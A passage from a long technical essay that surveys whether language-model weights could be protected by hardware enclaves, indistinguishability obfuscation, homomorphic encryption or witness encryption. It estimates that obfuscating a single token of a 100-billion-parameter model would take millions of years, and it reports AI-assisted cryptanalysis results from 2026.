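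Better chips could narrow the gap. In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips with built-in protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are for embedded equipment and are much too small for a leading language model, but they show that a manufacturer can choose to protect a chip against the machine's owner. Doing the same for a server with several GPUs and a terabyte of memory would be much harder, because much more of the data moves between separate components. Researchers have also tried keeping only a small, essential part of a model inside a TEE and running the rest on an ordinary GPU.

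### Sealed models for selected customers

The AI market already uses hardware protection, for customers the developer knows. In 2025 Google announced that organisations could run its proprietary Gemini models on servers in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, with Nvidia's confidential computing to protect the model and the customer's data. A bank or a ministry can use Gemini this way without sending its documents to Google.

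Such a deal relies on more than hardware to protect the model. Google knows who its customers are and has contracts with them, and a bank that took apart a server to steal a model would risk far more than it could gain. Biddle and colleagues had thought goods sold to companies were safer for much the same reason.

A model released in this form would also no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense. It would run only on chips that the developer approves, which are currently recent, expensive and made by a few companies. If the developer's key server closed, the model would stop working for new users. Users could keep their data on their own machines, but they could fine-tune the model only if the approved software allowed it. For hobbyists and researchers, it would be much like a rented model, but less convenient.

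### Smaller hardware and more mathematics

If large sealed machines leak, a developer might seal something smaller and protect the rest with cryptography, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with their memory devices. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), under which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs with the same behaviour. The hardware only has to keep one fixed-size key secret, whatever the size of the program. Unlike a one-time program, the obfuscated program can run any number of times. The security proof relies on one-way functions and on widely studied but unproven assumptions about the inner structure of block ciphers.

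Saha and colleagues built a version from a standard type of key-storage device and parts of PRESENT, a small cipher for low-powered equipment. They report very small overheads and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first practical demonstration of iO. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with six gates, five input bits and two output bits. The circuit has only 32 possible inputs, so anyone could hide its wiring by publishing a table of the 32 answers, without the device or any cryptography. The test shows that the parts work together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the method could handle a language model, which needs trillions of times as many gates for every step.

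## 2013–2026: indistinguishability obfuscation becomes possible in theory

HardCODE needs a chip, but cryptographers can build iO from mathematics alone. Barak and colleagues proposed iO in 2001 as a weaker goal than VBB obfuscation. Nobody had a plausible construction until 2013, and the first construction that relied only on well-studied assumptions came in 2020. General-purpose obfuscation is therefore probably possible, but in a narrower sense than most people would expect.

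### What iO guarantees

Take two circuits, C₀ and C₁, that have the same size and give the same output on every input. Under iO, no efficient attacker can tell which of them the obfuscator started from. In symbols, every efficient attacker D satisfies

|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

where λ is the scheme's security setting and ε is negligible, as in the VBB definition. The obfuscator must also run in polynomial time and preserve the program's behaviour exactly.

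For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are the same polynomial. A program could calculate it either way, and a programmer can pad the shorter version with useless steps until the two are equally large. After obfuscation, a user can't tell which formula the program uses. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) use a bigger example with 16th powers and compare iO to simplification. An obfuscator that reduced all equivalent programs to the same standard form would hide all the programmer's choices, but finding that form is probably infeasible. With iO, the result only has to look standard to an efficient attacker.

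The definition avoids the 2001 counterexample because it applies only to pairs of programs that behave identically. The attack distinguished C, which contains a secret, from the all-zeros program Z. These programs give different outputs on one input, so iO doesn't guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. If two versions of C behave identically, D′ gives the same answer for both.

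However, an obfuscator can satisfy this definition and still hide nothing. An attacker can recover the source code of Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable program even after obfuscation, because the attack works on any circuit with the same behaviour. iO does hide any difference between equivalent programs. It would hide the credit card number in Barak's example of a careless comment, because the program behaves the same with zeros in its place.

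### As good as any obfuscator

An inefficient version of iO is easy to build. The obfuscator goes through all circuits up to the size of the original in a fixed order, tests each on every input, and outputs the first whose results all match the original's. Two equivalent circuits of the same size always lead to the same output, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which one was obfuscated. But with n input bits, each test can take 2ⁿ runs.

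This search would be efficient if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Most cryptography would then be breakable, but iO would still exist. Cryptographers therefore usually combine iO with one-way functions, which provide the secrecy that iO alone may lack.

Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved in 2007 that efficient iO is "best possible", meaning it hides whatever any other obfuscator of similar output size could hide, including obfuscators that nobody has invented yet.

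1. Pad P with useless steps until it is as large as B(P).
2. The padded P and B(P) now have the same size and behaviour, so nobody can efficiently tell iO(padded P) from iO(B(P)).
3. Anyone who has B(P) can run iO on it themselves, so iO(B(P)) reveals nothing that B(P) doesn't.
4. Therefore iO(padded P) reveals nothing that B(P) doesn't.

So iO, given enough padding, can hide the full model M inside the gated model if any obfuscator can. But a developer can't use the theorem to find out whether such an obfuscator exists.

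### A key that the program uses but does not reveal

Cryptographers usually prove that iO hides a secret by finding an equivalent program that doesn't contain the secret. In 2014 Sahai and Brent Waters introduced a general method for this, called punctured programming. One of their examples turns a private encryption program into a public key, as Diffie and Hellman had suggested.

The scheme uses two functions. Stretch turns a random 128-bit string r into a 256-bit string that looks random. F takes a secret key K and a string t and returns a random-looking mask. To encrypt a message m, the program outputs

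t = Stretch(r) and c = m ⊕ F(K, t)

The owner knows K, so they can calculate the mask from t and remove it. The public key is an obfuscated version of this encryption program, which takes m and r as inputs. Everyone gets a copy, and anyone who extracted K from it could read all the owner's messages.

Suppose an attacker wants to read one message, encrypted with the string t\*. The proof changes the setting in stages that no efficient attacker could notice:

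1. Replace t\* with a truly random 256-bit string. Stretch has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs out of 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the new t\* is almost certainly not one of them.
2. Replace K in the program with a punctured key, which can calculate F(K, t) for every t except t\*. The program only ever applies F to outputs of Stretch, so it never needs the missing value and behaves exactly as before. By the definition of iO, nobody can detect the swap.
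3. The mask for t\* now looks completely random to the attacker, who has no key that can calculate it. Replace it with a truly random mask, which hides m.

The attacker can't read the message after the last change and couldn't have noticed any of the changes, so they couldn't read it before the first one either. The punctured key exists only in the proof. The program real users get contains K and is padded to the size of the punctured version, but they still can't extract K.

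Each player's keys in the AACS tree worked the same way, with one secret per level that together covered every leaf except the player's own. For 256-bit strings, the tree has 256 levels, so a punctured key contains 256 secrets of 16 bytes each, or about 4 kilobytes in total.

The method works here because Sahai and Waters designed the encryption program to have an equivalent version without the critical value, whereas most programs that contain a secret have no such version.

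### Multilinear maps and the attacks on them

Sanjam Garg, Sahai, Waters and three others published the first candidate for general-purpose iO in 2013, which Sahai called an "iron wall". It depended on computing with numbers that stay hidden.

A simple way to hide a number x is to publish gˣ instead. For example, if g is 2 and we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. Multiplying 8 by 16 gives 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, the hidden form of 3 + 4 = 7. Anyone can therefore add hidden numbers without knowing what they are. In a large enough group, nobody knows how to recover x efficiently on an ordinary computer.

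Some elliptic curves also have a pairing, or bilinear map, which multiplies two hidden numbers. The result can't be multiplied again, because it belongs to a different group that has no pairing. Obfuscating a general program takes long chains of multiplications, so Garg and colleagues used a new tool called a multilinear map, which allows many.

The available multilinear maps hid each number under random noise. They also had a public test for whether a hidden number was zero, because users must be able to read a program's final output. When the number was zero, the test also produced a small leftover value that depended on the noise. In a zeroizing attack, the attacker collects these leftovers and solves equations for the secrets. In an annihilation attack, the attacker finds a formula that gives zero on the leftovers from one program but not on those from an equivalent program. The attacker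 can then tell the two programs apart, which iO should prevent. *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) reports that these attacks broke several of the maps and the obfuscators built on them.

Jain and colleagues describe years of attacks and repairs, much like the cycle Barak complained about in 2002. Most of the schemes had no security proof based on a simple assumption. The proofs that did exist often relied on assumptions invented for the purpose.

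Researchers then tried to use fewer multiplications. Huijia Lin found a construction that needed maps of degree 30, meaning products of up to 30 hidden numbers, and later work reduced the requirement to degree three. But the only known maps of degree three were the ones that kept breaking. Degree two would be enough, because pairings are maps of degree two, and cryptographers had used and trusted them for years.

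### The 2020 construction and its assumptions

Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai reached degree two in 2020. Their *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* proves that iO exists if four problems are hard:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Every equation is slightly wrong.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** Most of the equations are exactly right, but a few have completely random answers. With 10,000 unknowns, one equation in 100 might be wrong. An attacker could pick 10,000 equations and hope that they are all correct, but the chance is about one in 4 × 10⁴³.
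- **A local pseudorandom generator.** This function expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. It might expand a million bits into four million.
- **The decision linear assumption (DLIN).** Given the hidden forms of x, y, xr and ys in a group with a pairing, an attacker can't tell the hidden form of r + s from a random element.

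Cryptographers had introduced all of these assumptions for other purposes. DLIN dates from 2004, and coding theorists studied problems related to LPN in the 1950s. Jain and colleagues later showed that the construction doesn't need LWE. In 2024 Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the generator with sparse LPN, where each equation is modulo 2 and involves only a few unknowns. Their version relies on DLIN and two variants of LPN, so fewer unrelated assumptions could turn out to be wrong.

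All these proofs need to assume subexponential hardness, which roughly means that any attack on a problem of size n takes at least 2 to the power nᶜ steps, for some fixed c above zero. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### From functional encryption to iO

The construction first produces functional encryption, a type of encryption in which each key reveals the result of one particular function of the encrypted data and nothing else. An obfuscator can use it as follows for a circuit C with three input bits:

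1. The obfuscated program consists of one ciphertext, which contains C and an empty string, and four function keys.
2. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones. One contains C and the string 0, and the other contains C and the string 1. To run C on the input 101, the user keeps the one with 1.
3. The next two keys each add a bit in the same way, so the user goes from 1 to 10 to 101.
4. The last key reveals C(101), and nothing else about C.

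With n input bits, the program needs only n + 1 keys, but the function behind each key has to create two ciphertexts for the next level. The encryption has to be compact, because if creating a ciphertext took as long as running the next function, each level would be at least twice as large as the one below it, and 128 levels would multiply the size by 2¹²⁸. Jain and colleagues explain that other researchers' methods can turn an obfuscator into efficient iO if its output is even slightly smaller than the full table of C's answers, growing like 2 to the power n(1 − ε) instead of 2ⁿ.

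To get this saving, Jain and colleagues first break the computation into pieces in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. This step uses many random bits, which the local generator produces from a short seed. The seed must stay hidden while the user computes with it. Pairings can handle formulas that multiply two hidden numbers together, but the generator's formulas multiply at least five.

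LPN closes this gap. Let σ be the seed. The obfuscator publishes a random matrix A and the list

b = sA + e + σ

where s is a much shorter list of secret numbers and e is mostly zeros. By the LPN assumption, b looks random and reveals nothing about σ. The program then calculates with b − sA, which equals σ except in the few places where e isn't zero. Since A and b are public, the formula can multiply them as often as it likes. It still multiplies up to five entries of s together, so the obfuscator calculates all products of up to three entries in advance and hides the results. Any product of five is then a product of just two hidden numbers. The list of products is affordable because s is so short, and a compressed list of corrections repairs the outputs that e spoiled.

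This result settled whether iO can exist, as far as that is possible without first proving that P and NP differ. It did not make iO practical, and Jain and colleagues list efficiency first among the open problems.

### One proof step for every possible input

Even if running time is ignored, the proof guarantees little security for programs with long inputs. It takes two equivalent circuits, C₀ and C₁, replaces one with the other one input at a time, and shows that an attacker has only a small chance of detecting each replacement. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ replacements, and these chances add up. In 2022, Jain and Jin called this the input-length barrier in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* and wrote that all known general constructions ran into it.

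They also give an informal argument for why it is hard to avoid. A security proof shows how to turn any successful attacker into a solver for some hard problem. Suppose an attacker cheats by picking two programs that agree everywhere except on one input, x\*. The attacker can easily tell the obfuscated versions apart by running them on x\*, but this doesn't count as a break because the programs aren't equivalent. If the proof's method can't detect the cheating, it must turn this attacker into a fast solver too, which would mean the problem wasn't hard. To detect the cheating, the method has to check that the two programs are equivalent, and the obvious way is to try every input.

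A 1,000-word prompt to a language model is about 48,000 bits, so the proof would need 2^48,000 steps. To keep the attacker's total chance of success below 2^−128, the chance at each step has to be below 2^−48,128. If the assumptions give a chance of 2^(−λ^c) per step, with c = 1/2, the security parameter λ must exceed 2.3 billion, compared with 128 or 256 in ordinary encryption.

The barrier limits what anyone can prove, and nobody has turned it into an attack. A model obfuscated with a much smaller λ might still be secure, but its developer would be relying on the absence of known attacks, as sellers of commercial obfuscation already do.

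Jain and Jin avoided the barrier for some programs. When two circuits have a short mathematical proof of equivalence, the proof can be converted into a series of small changes that turn one circuit into the other. One change might replace "a AND (b OR c)" with "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)". This involves only three bits, so checking it takes eight cases, however long the program's input is. Their obfuscator works gate by gate, and the security loss depends on the size of each change instead of the length of the input. They assume LWE, one-way functions, and ordinary iO for small circuits.

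The same method covers Turing machines, which are mathematical models of programs that accept inputs of any length. The two machines must be provably equivalent in Cook's theory PV, a logical system that formalises reasoning with efficient computations. The 2022 version required subexponentially hard iO for circuits. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) needs only polynomially hard iO and other standard assumptions. It extends punctured programming so that a proof can reprogram a function on all of its inputs at once instead of one by one.

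These results would help with a language model only if the developer had a second program and a short proof that the two always produce the same outputs. Jain and Jin provide such proofs for punctured keys. Retraining a network nearly always changes some of its outputs, so two sets of trained weights would rarely be equivalent. A developer would probably have to build the equivalent program by hand around the part that needs hiding.

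### Candidates that might survive quantum computers

A quantum computer could efficiently recover x from gˣ, which would break every construction that uses pairings. This is a serious weakness for a published model, because anyone can download the obfuscated file and keep it until they have such a computer.

As of August 2026, nobody had built iO that resists quantum computers from well-founded assumptions, according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026). The natural replacement for pairings is LWE. In most recent attempts, the obfuscated program contains an encrypted circuit and some hints that let users decrypt its outputs. The designers then assume that the hints reveal nothing more. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, reviewed these assumptions and proposed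 a new one:

| Assumption | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Counterexample that uses the hints |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Counterexample that uses leaked noise |
| Subspace flooding | Attack that uses the hints |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Counterexample that uses leaked noise |
| Circular security with random opening (new) | No known attack |

Evasive LWE shows how a hint can help an attacker. The attacker gets a list of slightly wrong equations for a public matrix B, and a hint R for which BR equals another matrix, P. Multiplying the equations by R gives a similar list for P. The assumption is roughly that if this new list looks random, the hint is harmless. In the private-coin version, the attacker doesn't see the random choices behind P. Hsieh and colleagues found cases where the errors in the new list have a recognisable pattern, much like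 the leftovers in the zeroizing attacks. Under their own assumption, the same multiplication gives an exact equality that users could already calculate, so it leaves no errors to study.

A counterexample is less damaging than an attack. It shows that an assumption fails in some specially constructed case, so nobody can rely on the assumption as stated. Hair and Sahai point out that the counterexamples to private-coin evasive LWE don't break the witness encryption schemes that relied on it. Those schemes have lost their security proofs but may still be secure.

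Affine determinant programs, which don't depend on LWE, have done worse. Several cryptographers extended this approach to obfuscation and witness encryption in 2026. Three of them then helped find an attack that breaks the original scheme and their extension for sparse circuits.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) showed that a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions, like F in the public-key example, would be enough to obfuscate every circuit, provided that LWE is subexponentially hard. Nobody has yet built such a method from LWE alone.

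### AI-found attacks in 2026

In 2026 AI models became capable of serious attempts to break cryptographic assumptions. In July Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos: an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, and an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme under evaluation as a future standard. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the HAWK attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, which larger keys could restore. HAWK relies on a lattice problem that none of the main iO constructions use. But the attack only combined well-known tools in a way that experts had missed, which is a reason for caution about assumptions that few people have studied, including the newest ones for iO.

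On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3SAT. In this problem, the solver has to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis was that this takes time exponential in n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic found take

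2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. But it grows faster than n⁰·⁹, n⁰·⁹⁹ or any other fixed power below 1. Subexponential hardness, as iO needs it, requires only some power above zero, so a speed-up of this size is compatible with it. In practice the algorithm changes nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹'⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

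Cryptographers have known since 2003 of a slightly subexponential attack on binary LPN, which takes about 2 to the power n/log n steps, as *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) recounts. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (October 2026), Gao, Han and Hu used AI tools to find similar attacks on several lattice schemes, including FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured LWE with small errors. With a million unknowns, their formula gives roughly 2¹⁹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps if its smaller terms are ignored, while subexponential hardness with c equal to 1/2 requires only 2¹'⁰⁰⁰. They say the results don't reduce the schemes' practical security at current sizes.

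Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 were a bigger change. Many practical schemes use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems, including versions of LWE, in about n^(log n) steps. That grows more slowly than 2^(nᶜ) for every c above zero, so these problems can't provide subexponential hardness against quantum computers.

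The attack is far from practical. It gains its advantage only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use structures of degree 256 to 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had received the results in advance, estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now.

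Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack, classical or quantum, on the mainstream schemes based on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they can resist quantum computers, and other results in the same collection strengthened their theoretical foundation. The LWE assumption in the 2020 iO construction is unstructured, and the later versions don't need LWE at all. The new assumption of Hsieh and colleagues also uses unstructured LWE, so these results support it a little. But the earlier lattice candidates failed because of their hints, and we can learn little about hints from evidence about plain LWE.

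AI has also helped researchers construct schemes. Hair and Sahai built a witness encryption scheme and proved it secure against any attacker who uses the underlying group only through its basic operations. They credit OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra with all the major proof ideas. The scheme needs neither pairings nor multilinear maps, but witness encryption is weaker than iO, and real attackers may exploit details of a particular group.

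On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and published no methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Those standards don't use pairings, which DLIN relies on, so this reassurance doesn't extend to DLIN, but the statement contains no evidence against DLIN either.

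CIRG recommends hybrid encryption, which combines schemes based on different mathematics and stays secure as long as one of them does. By contrast, the iO proofs require all of their assumptions to hold. If an attack disproved DLIN alone, the current proofs would fail even if LPN remained hard.

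## 2014–2026: the cost of running an obfuscated program

The iO constructions show that general-purpose obfuscation is probably possible, but a developer would also need enough computing power to use it. In practice, people have used cryptography to obfuscate only tiny programs, which check passwords, match patterns or take a handful of input bits.

### The first working obfuscator

Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, built the first working obfuscator of the type that Garg and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It accepts any formula made of AND, XOR and NOT gates that gives a one-bit answer, and it works in three steps:

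1. It turns the formula into a series of matrices (square grids of numbers), with two for each step of the calculation. One is for an input bit of 0 and the other for a 1. The user picks one matrix from each pair and multiplies them in order, and one entry of the product gives the answer.
2. It inserts random matrices that cancel only if the user multiplies in the right order. With three steps, the user gets A₁R₁, R₁⁻¹A₂R₂ and R₂⁻¹A₃, whose product is A₁A₂A₃.
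3. It hides every entry with a multilinear map, which also stops a user from treating the same input bit as 0 in one step and 1 in another.

The largest program they obfuscated checks a 16-bit password and contains 15 AND gates. The obfuscated version takes up 31 gigabytes, and testing one password takes 11 minutes on 32 processor cores. They chose a low security setting, at which the best known attacks should take about 2⁵² steps, or 52 days at a billion steps a second.

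Apon and colleagues also published an obfuscated 14-bit password check as a challenge. Four other cryptographers found a faster way to run it and tried all 16,384 possible passwords in about 17.5 minutes on 22 computers. They didn't have to break the multilinear map, because anyone who can run a program with so few inputs can learn everything it does by trying them all. Apon and colleagues acknowledge that a stored hash protects a password far more efficiently. They used password checks only because their general method couldn't yet handle anything more interesting.

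### Larger programs of narrower kinds

By 2016 a framework called 5Gen could obfuscate an 80-bit password check, which has far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. But *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE* (Cousins, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, 2018) notes that cryptographers no longer believe the constructions behind these first two systems are secure.

In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017), Halevi, Halevi and colleagues used a different multilinear map, and no attack known at the time worked on their system. They obfuscated a machine with about 100 internal states that reads 80 bits of input, four at a time. Such a machine can check whether a text contains any of 100 forbidden strings. It could therefore serve as a crude check H for the gated model, but only for prompts of ten characters.

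To get this far, Halevi and colleagues gave up the protection against treating one input bit as both 0 and 1. Keeping it would have made their parameters at least hundreds of times larger. Without it, the obfuscator is safe only for read-once programs, which look at each part of the input once, whereas a neural network uses every part repeatedly. Doubling the number of steps in the program also makes the file about 16 times larger and the obfuscation about 32 times slower. The researchers doubted that any scheme of the time could handle much larger programs.

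Cousins and colleagues chose an even narrower class, conjunctions, which check an input against a pattern. The pattern 0\*1\*, for example, accepts any four bits whose first is 0 and third is 1. They could test an input against a 64-bit pattern in 2.5 seconds, and against a 32-bit pattern in 43 milliseconds on a desktop computer. They also used obfuscated conjunctions to recognise handwritten characters, a simple form of machine learning. The obfuscated program hides its pattern only if the pattern is hard to guess.

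### Diamond iO

The most active attempt to build general-purpose iO is Machina iO, a project of the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) uses matrix multiplications in place of the repeated encryption in the older method of building iO from functional encryption. In theory, the scheme covers all circuits. Its security depends partly on private-coin evasive LWE, for which cryptographers have found counterexamples, and partly on a new assumption.

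In the June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimated that the new step takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the time needed to run an obfuscated program. Even if the step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described iO's running time as "literally galactic", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* (2026). He compared the field to the early days of succinct proofs, another cryptographic tool, and suggested that researchers and AI could now reduce the overhead by several orders of magnitude.

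The team has working code, but it leaves out most of the difficult parts. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami explained that the code could perform only linear operations on the encrypted data, hid a key instead of a whole circuit, and might use parameters that were too optimistic. Even so, obfuscating a circuit with four input bits could take over six hours and produce 50 gigabytes, according to Zero Knowledge's podcast newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table of 16 answers could replace the circuit. In *Machina iO*, PSE planned to demonstrate a program with 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026, or at least to estimate what one would cost.

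| System | Program | What it covers | Time to obfuscate | File size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues (2014) | 16-bit password check | Any formula, in principle | 6.5 hours | 31 GB | 11 minutes |
| 5Gen (2016) | 80-bit password check | Any formula, in principle | 3.3 hours | 8.3 GB | 3 minutes |
| Halevi and colleagues (2017) | 100-state machine, 80-bit input | Read-once programs | 23 days | 9 TB | Under 25 minutes |
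| Cousins and colleagues (2018) | 64-bit pattern | Conjunctions | 6.7 hours | 750 GB | 2.5 seconds |
| Machina iO prototype | 4-bit circuit | Any circuit, in theory | Over 6 hours | 50 GB | Not reported |

### One token of a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With 100 billion parameters and 1,000 gates per operation, one token takes

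10¹¹ × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ gates

The 80-bit password check has 79 AND gates, so one token takes about 2.5 trillion times as many. The machine that Halevi and colleagues obfuscated is larger, but as an ordinary circuit it would need at most about two million gates, assuming ten gates for each of the 10,000 possible moves between states at each of the 20 steps. One token still takes 100 million times as many gates as that, and a read-once obfuscator couldn't handle a language model anyway.

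5Gen took about 2.3 seconds per gate to run its password check. At that rate, one token would take 14 million years, and the file would fill 21 trillion gigabytes. This estimate depends on four assumptions:

- **The model has 100 billion parameters.** With ten times fewer, the count falls to 20 trillion gates, and with ten times more it rises to 2 quadrillion. A circuit always runs all its gates, so a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses only a small share of its parameters at each step, might need a circuit that includes all 2.8 trillion.
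- **Each parameter takes two operations.** This is right only if the program can reuse its work on earlier tokens. Giving the user those intermediate results in plain form would reveal the model's insides, so the program would have to encrypt them or start again each time. Starting again with ten tokens of text multiplies the count by about ten, and with 1,000 tokens by about 1,000.
- **Each operation takes 1,000 gates.** Low-precision arithmetic might need only 100, which gives 20 trillion gates, while 10,000 would give 2 quadrillion. The one-time program for Kimi also came to 20 trillion, at about 200 gates per multiplication and none for additions.
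- **The cost grows in proportion to the number of gates.** This is generous. When Apon and colleagues went from an 8-bit password to a 16-bit one, the file became 18 times larger. If the real cost per gate were ten times higher, a token would take 140 million years, and if it were ten times lower, 1.4 million.

Even if all four assumptions are too pessimistic by a factor of ten, generating a token would still take 1,400 years. Faster or more numerous computers would shorten that time, but the estimate also uses the speed of a system that cryptographers no longer trust.

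### How far the overhead could fall

*Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient iO scheme must add at least about s/log s gates to some circuits of s gates. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve even for algorithms that use random choices. If that assumption is false, a perfect obfuscator with no overhead exists.

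For 2 × 10¹⁴ gates, the logarithm is about 48, so the minimum overhead is around 2% if the unstated constant in the bound is close to one. An overhead that small would not change the estimate. Today's obfuscators are far from that limit, so they have plenty of room to improve. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents circuits for a signature scheme that needs iO to be secure. It leaves the circuits unobfuscated because even the best available method, whose overhead grows only slightly faster than the circuit, would have made them too large.

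Another approach is to obfuscate less, since only a small part of many programs is secret. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (2025), by Jain, Jin and colleagues, divides a program into a public part and a secret part and shows how to make an obfuscated file whose size depends only on the secret part. As in Jain and Jin's earlier work, the method works when there is a short mathematical proof that the programs being compared are equivalent. Extending it to all equivalent programs requires tools that nobody has yet built from standard assumptions.

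This would be very useful for a program with one secret key and a large public database, but it helps little with a language model, where nearly everything except the short program that multiplies the matrices is secret. In the gated model, a developer could make M public and hide only the check H, but M is what the attacker wants.

Even if a developer could confine everything dangerous to 0.1% of the weights, those 100 million parameters would still take 200 billion gates per token, 2.5 billion times as many as in the 80-bit password check. The result of Jain, Jin and colleagues limits only the size of the file, so the user's computer might still have to do cryptographic work for the public part on every run.

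### Homomorphic encryption and the key holder

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is usually used to let a customer send an encrypted prompt to a company, which runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights, so that users could run the model on their own computers without seeing the weights.

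The user then gets an encrypted answer, and the key that decrypts it also decrypts the weights. The developer must therefore keep the key and decrypt each answer on request. This turns the release back into a service, in which the user does most of the computing. A dishonest user could also send an encrypted weight and claim it was an answer, so the developer would need proof that each request came from running the model.

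Blockchain developers have the same difficulty with FHE. According to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, many of their designs divide the key among a committee whose members decrypt results together. A committee could hold the key to a model in the same way, so that no single member could leak the weights. But its members would have to stay online for as long as anyone used the model, and enough of them acting together could still decrypt everything.

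Calculating with encrypted data is also slow. If each encrypted gate took ten milliseconds, a single processor core would need about 63,000 years to run the 200 trillion gates for one token. Methods that pack thousands of numbers into each encrypted block are much faster for neural networks, but still far slower than ordinary computing.

FHE could still let obfuscation run with much less computation. The developer could obfuscate only a small program, rather than the whole model, and have that program replace the key holder. The user would run the encrypted model and produce a short proof that they ran it correctly. The small program would check the proof and then decrypt the answer. This idea dates back to 2013 work by Garg and colleagues and is the last step on Suegami's roadmap to practical iO.

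A system of equations describing one standard proof checker has about 400,000 unknown bits. If the small program needed only that many gates, it would take about eleven days per answer at 5Gen's speed, instead of millions of years per token. It would probably need many more gates, and the user would still have to run the model under encryption and produce the proof. Short proofs of this kind also raise a theoretical problem, because false proofs exist even though nobody can feasibly find one. If two versions of the small program gave different outputs on a false proof, they wouldn't be strictly equivalent, and the basic iO guarantee wouldn't cover them.

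### Witness encryption

Witness encryption locks a message so that anyone with a witness, meaning a solution to a chosen puzzle, can open it. It came close to practical use in November 2026, when Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, presented a scheme whose encrypted message takes up about 8.5 gigabytes. A laptop can encrypt in seconds, and decrypt in seconds once the user has a short proof that they know a witness. For the same puzzle and security level, Hair and Sahai's basic scheme from earlier that year would need over 100 billion gigabytes.

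Much of the improvement came from a short search at the end. A user with a witness can combine the published numbers so that only one secret number is missing, then find it by testing about 700 million candidates. An attacker without a witness has to guess four such numbers at once, which is infeasible. The puzzle can be almost any condition a program can check, because the scheme encrypts to a general-purpose proof checker. But someone has to generate that checker's setup honestly, since anyone who kept the secret random numbers used to generate it could open every message. The scheme also uses pairings, so a quantum computer could break it.

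Given such rapid progress, the estimate for language models may not be permanent. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely reduced the work of decryption by a factor of about 1.4 million. The same improvement in running obfuscated programs would cut 14 million years per token to about ten years. However, Hair and Sahai designed their scheme to show that their approach was possible, and the early improvements to such a scheme are often the easiest.

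A developer could release a model's weights in encrypted form and use witness encryption to protect the decryption key. Anyone who met a set condition, such as holding a signed licence from a regulator, could then recover the key without an online server. But the first person to do so could post the key, as Arnezami did with the disc key. A program that decrypted the weights and ran them immediately would still expose them in memory the first time it ran.

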